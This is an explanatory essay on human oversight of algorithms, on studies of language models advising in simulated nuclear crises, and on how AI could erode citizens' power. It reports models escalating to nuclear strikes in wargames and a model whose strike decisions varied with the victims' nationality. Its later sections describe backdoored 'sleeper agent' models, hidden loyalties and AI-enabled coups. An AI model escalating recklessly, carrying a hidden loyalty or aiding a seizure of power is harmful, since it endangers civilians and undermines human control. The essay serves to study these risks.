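Officials sometimes override software and sometimes trust it too much. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies showing that American judges frequently overrode risk scores that favoured release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. But police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

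Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The workers could also consider the allegation and the family's records, which didn't depend on the score.

Some apparent automation bias may be ordinary respect for advice. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who made the same prediction. However, the civil servants took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

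Language models may be harder to check because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received correct advice in every case scored 85 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent.

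In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Wrong answers from the assistant still lowered accuracy when people were paid for correct answers and told how they had done.

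Neither experiment involved officials or soldiers, and the best current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. The experiments still show that following a language model can lead people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided, even after they have been trained.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how several of these problems can combine. On 23 March, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

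The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the crew had so little reason to doubt the software:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad. The Tornado met them as it descended towards its base.
- The aircraft should have answered an electronic signal that asks whether it is a friend, but its equipment had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second way of asking.
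- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The crew followed their rules of engagement, and the Army had taught them to trust the machine, so "automation bias" is an incomplete explanation.

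Commanders then added a human check. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes the check and its failure in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). Units left the software in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, and either did not know or forgot that the system would then fire by itself. The first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

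The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the crews faced nine ballistic missiles in an area where friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war (two out of 11) hit friendly aircraft.

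But Patriot also engaged all nine missiles and almost certainly stopped every one. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of use, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

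### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green studied 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people usually can't oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes governments and the public more willing to accept algorithms they should reject.

Green's best example is the Wisconsin court that let judges use a secret risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. Green points out that the score has no use if it may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. To improve sentences, it must change some of them, and the judge then needs a way to tell which changes are improvements. Green wants governments to fix or abandon an algorithm that they trust only because people will frequently overrule it.

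Human review that catches half of a system's errors is better than no review if the government would use the system anyway. If the government adopts the system only because a human will check it, the fair comparison is with not using the system at all. With Lavender's reported figures, a reviewer who catches half the errors would still miss 1,850. Without Lavender, the army would avoid those errors but make others when choosing targets some other way.

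*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human absorbs the blame after an accident and protects the reputation of the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of its cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave much less attention to the control room's design and the managers who had put up with faulty equipment.

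The officer in the F-18 case was in a similar position. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. Elish does not claim that operators are blameless. The operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but they were working with wrong information from a system that other people had designed.

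### Can better design restore control?

Training is the most popular remedy, but its record is mixed. The West Point results are encouraging, but the Pakistani doctors made more mistakes when given bad advice, despite 20 hours of training. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and gave them practice with similar incidents. Hawley reports that by 2017 similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He blames short courses, rote drills and a personnel system that moves soldiers to new jobs before they become experts.

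Many policies also require software to explain its output. But in several of the experiments that Green reviews, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more.

Staged disclosure, in which the reviewer sees the evidence and records a decision before seeing the software's, has better support. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first, for example by delaying the AI's answer, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary AI explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. Staged disclosure also takes time, and it would not have helped the Patriot crew, who had no good evidence of their own to consider.

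Limits on the number of cases can protect that time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, ten officers working 40 hours each can review 2,400 cases a week, and the rest have to wait. Evidence from real offices is thin, but in a 1993 laboratory study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitoring an automated system missed many more of its failures when they had two other tasks to do. A limit will probably fail if managers still reward whoever clears the most cases, or if an army suspends it whenever a war begins.

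Planted errors can measure c. An auditor secretly adds recommendations known to be wrong and counts how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 120 out of 200, c is about 0.6, give or take seven percentage points. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted errors may also improve performance, since Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced the number of rare targets people missed. The auditor must choose realistic errors, though, and cannot plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. In a targeting system, a separate safeguard would have to stop any planted target that a reviewer approved.

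Green would require an agency to produce this kind of evidence before it uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the system in writing, show that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval. An army cannot publish everything about its targeting software, but it could give the same evidence to an independent inspector or a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

Hawley accepts that a large missile attack calls for a highly automated defence. In such a defence, people keep control mainly through the limits they set in advance. The British inquiry thought Patriot's criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have saved the Tornado without requiring the crew to think faster.

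## How do AI models behave in simulated wars and nuclear crises?

During the war in Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Claude to assess intelligence and simulate battles. The next step could be to ask a language model whether to escalate a conflict. Nobody can safely test such advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have models play national leaders in simulated ones. The models often escalate, and some use nuclear weapons. But their choices vary so much with the game's rules and the prompt's wording, and even its language, that the simulations are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a particular crisis.

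### How a simulation works

A program sends the model a text describing a country, its leader, its forces and the crisis. The text usually ends with a list of actions, which may range from concessions to a nuclear attack. The model replies with a choice and its reasons. The program gets a reply for the other side in the same way, works out the result, adds it to the text and sends the text back for the next turn.

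Some war simulations use fixed rules to work out the result of a player's move, while others ask a language model to describe it. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns that when open-ended games rely on a model's description, a model's words determine both what a player attempts and what happens next. If the model acting as referee describes a border skirmish as an invasion, the players will respond as if it were one.

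### The first studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model that had not been trained on people's ratings of its answers, so that training may have encouraged restraint in the others.

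The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

A more cautious AI can also encourage an opponent to act aggressively. In a Taiwan exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the Americans playing China became more willing to move aggressively against an AI-led US National Security Council, partly because they thought it was trying to minimise confrontation. This was a single exercise, and Chinese officials might have read the AI's behaviour differently.

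### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a much more detailed game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War. Alpha had more nuclear warheads, and Beta had the larger army.

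On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a public signal and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, and the program then revealed both actions. Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was 450. The models saw only descriptions of the options.

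The program also caused accidents. When a player chose an action at a nuclear level, which included announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. The player learned that this was an accident, but its opponent did not.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
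| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached level 450 or higher | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Reached full-scale nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. The last two rows count both sides of those games.

Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. When they were higher, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. When it played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

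Deadlines reversed these results. In one game, whoever held more territory at turn 15 would win an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. It lost all three of its games against Claude without deadlines but won all three with them.

GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times by accident. It had chosen a final warning in one case and several battlefield strikes in the other, but the simulation program raised both choices to 1,000, the level for full-scale nuclear war. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately.

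No model chose any of the eight options that gave ground, not even a symbolic concession. The mildest action they took was returning their forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at a nuclear level, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne reports "tactical nuclear use" in 95 per cent of games, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The figure for use counts every game in which a player reached 450 or higher, but two of the options above 450 are threats to attack cities, which a player could make without firing anything. Claude's highest action was one of these threats in 10 of its 14 appearances. The share of games with an actual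 nuclear strike may therefore be below 95 per cent, although it was probably still high. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models "routinely" used battlefield nuclear weapons.

### Did the models or the rules cause the escalation?

Payne's rules reward force. On each turn, the side that takes the more forceful action generally gains territory, and it gains more when the gap between the two actions is wider. A player who gets five points ahead wins. Nuclear attacks wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect the score. A negotiated settlement does not count as a win for either side. Under these rules, a leader who keeps the peace while the other side pushes forward will eventually lose, so GPT-5.2's defeats do not show that its restraint was bad policy.

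Some scenarios also include text that presses the models to attack. In one, the player reads that an enemy nuclear strike is coming, that hesitation means annihilation and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". This scenario has a deadline and the calmer ones do not, so the deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the wording. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of this scenario without an enforced deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline mattered.

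In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got very different results. The two analysts, from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Lawrence Livermore, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves and set their own goals. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

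League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to training data full of Cold War writing about coercion and deterrence. Both explanations could be right, since a model may have learned from that writing how to pursue the goal it receives. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed both the goals and the menu of options from Payne's design. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario to separate the effects of these two changes.

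Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain everything. Claude playing itself used nuclear weapons by turn four, while GPT-5.2 playing itself never did, though the two games used different scenarios. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining.

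### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with many separate questions instead of a long game. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked eight models each version five times, shuffling the order of the answer choices, and collected about 380,000 responses.

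In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended using nuclear force in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

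This figure is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which suggests far less restraint. The benchmark counts single answers, while Payne counts games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once. If each of two players has a 5 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, the chance that at least one does so within 15 turns is about 79 per cent. The benchmark also has no score to win, so a model loses nothing by choosing restraint.

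The recommendations depended on the country. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was the decision-maker and 10 per cent when the United States was. The difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Among the answers that were checked, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

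A model's behaviour in a crisis was also a poor predictor of its other advice. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often recommended not escalating, but it refused to cooperate in 69 per cent of its arms control answers. A ministry that tested it only on crises could easily assume, wrongly, that it would usually recommend cooperating on arms control.

### Why an inconsistent adviser is a problem

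The answers were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in at least one other. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 per cent.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one of every five answers to the same question, on average. An aide who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could then show the president only that answer. The president would see a confident argument and have no way of knowing that the model had argued for something else in the other runs.

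Some of this variation is deliberate, because Jensen and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's choice of words fairly random, and they changed the order of the options each time. Human advisers also disagree, and the researchers have no human answers to compare. But an office can ask a model the same question a hundred times and report how often it gave each answer, which it cannot do with a human adviser. A split of 60 to 40 would be a useful sign that the model has no firm recommendation.

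Asking a model the same question repeatedly cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers. League and Dawson noticed the same problem in their Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

### How small changes affect the choice

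In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest against a country with no nuclear weapons. A launch would win at once with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent gave each model the same prompt 30 times in each of four languages.

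In one version, the country was already far ahead and would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs, but never in Japanese. With the contest tied, its rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side would otherwise lose, Sonnet recommended a launch at least 90 per cent of the time in all four languages. Gemini Pro 3.1 showed a similar drop when its side was ahead, from 53 to 13 per cent. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a launch most of the time in any language.

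Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. The English figure is higher than the original 40 per cent, although the only change was an instruction to write out its analysis in English. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or millions of lives. Touchent suggests that the model draws on how Japanese writers have described nuclear war. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Claude also translated the prompts, so subtle differences in wording could account for some of the effect.

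Small changes can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to write private notes on how to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none.

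Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support writing prompts carefully, but the study tested only one small model, and the countries the model controlled still escalated over the 14 days. The score also does not measure whether a country achieved its aims or deterred an attack. If adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model escalate less, an official who wants a war can add one that makes it escalate more.

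Newer models' decisions can also depend on details such as the nationality of the people who would die. In an informal test on a personal blog, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, but struck in 27 of 32 when they were Iranian. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so the result may not hold even for other models from the same company.

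### What the simulations say about real decisions

A model playing a ruthless leader may be writing a fictional character, as a novelist would. Payne described Beta's leader as unpredictable and dramatic, and the models acted accordingly. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A real adviser's prompt would probably be closer to the direct question, so refusals might be common. However, an army could commission a model that does not refuse, or describe its planning to the model as an exercise.

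Fixed menus of options are another limitation, because real governments can stall, consult allies or open a secret channel to the enemy. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, and models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. The two experts could usually match these proposals to one of the original options, so the menu simplified the models' advice more often than it reversed it.

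Nobody knows the right decisions in a nuclear crisis, either, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war for researchers to study. A nuclear threat might stop an invasion or provoke a nuclear attack. The Taiwan exercise suggests that a model that never makes threats is not necessarily the safest adviser.

Few of these studies include human players for comparison, and people also escalate in wargames. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. In crisis simulations described in CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, most participants felt a pull to escalate even though they expected to gain little. Unless people play Payne's game under the same rules, we cannot say how much of the escalation is specific to AI.

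The models in the main studies also have newer successors, which may be more restrained or better at winning. Payne's rates and the benchmark's should therefore not be used to forecast how a model that a ministry buys today would behave.

The studies are evidence against relying on a single test. GPT-5.2 reached level 450 or higher in only one of its six appearances without a deadline, but in all eight with one. A safety test without deadlines would have made it look much more cautious than it was. A ministry should test the exact system it plans to use, with its own prompts and documents, and vary the deadline, the country and the language. The studies also show that training a model to be harmless does not reliably stop it from recommending a nuclear strike, at least in a game. Because models differ so much, switching to another supplier's model could change the military advice a government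 receives without any official deciding to change policy.

### Who decides on nuclear use?

No government has said that it will let a language model launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

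Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep the second promise while letting software detect the attack, estimate the damage and write the president's list of options.

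Outsiders cannot easily check either promise because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret. But the leaders who made the promises have little reason to give a machine the power to start a war that would probably kill them too. Using AI to save time is more tempting, because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour and a president may have only a few minutes to decide.

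Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war, even without control of a launch, by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

### The false alarm of 1983

The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov caught in 1983 shows how much a warning can matter. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that the Soviet warning system had reported five American intercontinental missiles. Investigators later concluded that the system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

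Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge the alert and report to his superiors, who would have advised the Soviet leadership. He could not launch anything himself. He had three reasons to doubt the alert: a real American attack would probably involve far more than five missiles, ground radar did not confirm the launch, and the satellite system was new. He reported a false alarm while still unsure that it was one. We cannot know whether the leadership would have retaliated if he had reported an attack, but they would have had only minutes to find the mistake.

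AI could help an officer in this position. Chatham House notes that AI can recognise patterns faster and analyse more data than people can, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Software trained on years of satellite images might have recognised the reflections at once.

Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year. Suppose also that the system detects every attack but raises one false alarm per decade. Over a century we would expect ten false alarms and 0.1 real ones, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. If AI cut the false alarms to one per century, about 9 per cent would be real, and an officer who doubted an alarm would still usually be right. But the officer might never have seen the system make a mistake, and automation bias would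 make the alarm even harder to doubt.

One of Payne's scenarios resembles the situation Petrov faced. The scenario text describes intelligence agencies as highly confident of an imminent nuclear attack, but the player's profile rates their confidence as only moderate. In one game, Claude noticed gaps in the intelligence and warned that acting on flawed intelligence could "trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It first returned its forces to their starting positions. In another game, Gemini ordered a full-scale nuclear attack on turn four.

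Petrov could check the satellite warning against radar, a separate source with different weaknesses. The United States also looks for confirmation from both satellites and radar before it treats a warning as real. An AI system that combined the two into one probability of attack might be more accurate on an ordinary day, but an officer who saw only that number would not know if the radar had detected nothing. Keeping the raw readings on a separate screen would preserve that check with very little extra effort.

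## Could delegation cost citizens their power over the state?

The Soviet warning system could only report an attack, so Petrov's superiors depended on him to tell them whether to believe the report. All governments depend on people's cooperation in a similar way. Soldiers and clerks can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it, and citizens can strike, protest or stop paying tax. If AI systems do more of the state's work, rulers may need this cooperation less.

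Researchers have described three ways citizens could permanently lose control of the state. Citizens might gradually lose influence without anyone trying to take it, a small group might use AI to seize power, or AI systems might use the state's authority for aims that nobody chose. All three are forecasts, but researchers can test many of their assumptions against history and current evidence.

### Gradual loss of influence

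Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make the first argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In outline, it runs:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI will do most of this work better or more cheaply, so states will need people less.
3. Competition will push governments and companies to hand more decisions to AI, even if their leaders would rather not.
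4. Citizens will fail to reverse this, because losing influence in one area weakens them in the others.

They conclude that states could slowly stop serving people even if no AI system rebelled. Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, mostly on earnings. If AI took over most jobs, governments would have to raise much of that money from the companies that own the AI. Ministers might then worry more about those companies moving abroad than about a general strike, and the companies could spend some of their profits campaigning for further automation.

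Oil states offer a partial test of the first premise, because they can fund themselves without taxing their people. Kuwait gives its citizens free healthcare and often a government job, but it has no personal income tax, so they had none to withhold when the emir suspended parliament in 2024. Norway is also rich in oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian.

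A state's need for labour is not enough to protect people. Slave owners needed labour, but this gave enslaved people little power because they could not safely refuse to work. The argument depends on whether AI makes it pointless for citizens to withhold their work.

The second premise is more plausible for desk work than for physical work. A ministry can already give an AI agent some of a clerk's tasks, but current humanoids are poor substitutes for nurses, bailiffs or prison guards. States will probably need the cooperation of some physical workers for years after they could manage without desk workers.

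Some evidence supports the third premise. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe. Nobody has found one, but governments and companies are adopting agents anyway.

The fourth premise has drawn the most criticism. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition, which would be very unusual. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could therefore produce strikes, bans or violent conflict well before AI can replace most workers.

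Institutions have adapted before. Courts stopped the Dutch SyRI system and helped to end Australia's Robodebt, though Robodebt ran for four years first. But its victims had lawyers, newspapers and votes that the government still had to take seriously. Citizens may find these harder to use after they have lost much of their economic influence, so acting early matters.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, thinks people can deal with gradual problems as they appear, with help from AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he also argues that handing decisions to an AI that reliably serves human interests could be good, since human officials are often selfish or incompetent. Such delegation may improve the quality of government, but a citizen who receives excellent services from a government that nobody can vote out has still lost power, as the Kuwaiti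 example suggests.

Davidson's main objection is that the argument doesn't explain why presidents and heads of AI companies would lose power too. If their AI systems tell them the truth and do what they want, they should see the danger coming, and there are few enough of them to agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite such AI is one-tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong aims.

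One reply is that someone can hold an office without controlling what is done in its name. Britain's king still appoints ministers and approves every law, but he doesn't choose the ministers or decide what the laws say. Critics answer that kings noticed when they were losing power, and that Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed.

The disagreement depends partly on whom a government's AI agents serve. If they follow a ministry's rules and targets, the minister may end up signing decisions that the agents have in effect already made. If they obey the president personally, the president keeps control and gains a much more obedient civil service than any in history, which would make it easier to seize power.

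### Seizure of power by a small group

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make the second argument in *AI-enabled coups*. It also has four main premises:

1. A small group that wants to seize power illegally needs help from many soldiers, police officers and officials.
2. Some of those people may refuse, which defeats some coups and deters others.
3. AI systems could do enough of their work to make their help unnecessary.
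4. The group could make sure that those systems obey it.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 supports the first two premises. Senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned to storm it on the second night, but officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was to lead the assault, refused to take part, and several army commanders stalled. The assault never took place, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next morning. Some officers may have exaggerated their defiance after the coup failed.

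But refusal often fails. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. In 1993 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an attack on the parliament building he had once defended. His defence minister asked for the order in writing, and then tanks shelled the building.

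Soldiers who refuse orders can also block a lawful government. In 1914 dozens of British cavalry officers in Ireland said they would rather be dismissed than act against opponents of Irish self-government, which Parliament was about to approve. AI soldiers would remove this danger, but they would also remove the protection that soldiers' refusal can give citizens.

American soldiers must disobey unlawful orders and can be court-martialed for carrying them out, as *Just follow orders or obey the law?* (Kiowa County Press) explains. However, a soldier who refuses an order bears the risk that a court will later find it lawful. *Reforming Military Obedience* (Opinio Juris, 2026) therefore calls for a right to refuse that soldiers could enforce in court. This right would strengthen the existing check on unlawful orders, but only as long as the military relies on human soldiers to carry orders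 out.

#### How much would a group need to automate?

No army could carry out a coup with robots alone today. People still charge, arm and launch drones that attack without a pilot, and any of those people could refuse. But plotters might not need robots to replace the whole army. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana and elsewhere, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers try to join whichever side they expect to win. A few hundred loyal machines around the parliament and the television station might persuade the rest of the army that the coup had already succeeded.

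A group could also use hacking to seize power. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* describes a scenario from Forethought in which a group breaks into many autonomous weapons at once during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and taking control of others. Past coups have succeeded with very few troops and excellent timing, so the group would mainly have to keep other forces from intervening. The scenario depends on armies having far more autonomous weapons than they do now.

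#### How could a group secure obedience?

The simplest way citizens could lose their power over the state is if military and government AI is built to obey the head of state. This might not look suspicious, because armies are supposed to follow their commander.

Another way is to train a *hidden loyalty* into a model, so that it behaves normally until it can help a particular person or group. An engineer, a company boss or a foreign intelligence service might do this. Experiments show that something similar is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. This trigger is much simpler than a lasting loyalty that includes planning a coup. If AI builds its own successors, a hidden loyalty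 could pass from one model to the next.

A group could also have exclusive access to much better AI than everybody else, and use it for planning, persuasion and hacking. Restricted access already exists on a small scale. Anthropic offers its Claude Mythos model only to approved organisations, but the public gets the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so many outsiders can use much of what Mythos can do. A company's access to its own unreleased models is more exclusive, but a lead of a few months may be too short to gain control of a country.

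#### Can rivals stop them?

Rulers and constitutions have long divided armed power between separate forces. Suppose a coup needs five units, each with a 20 per cent chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five run on the same AI model, a plotter with a 20 per cent chance of planting a hidden loyalty in it has the same chance of getting all five. The difference would be smaller in practice, because human commanders watch each other and so their units aren't fully independent. A government can preserve some of the protection that separate forces give by buying AI systems from several suppliers and keeping their updates separate.

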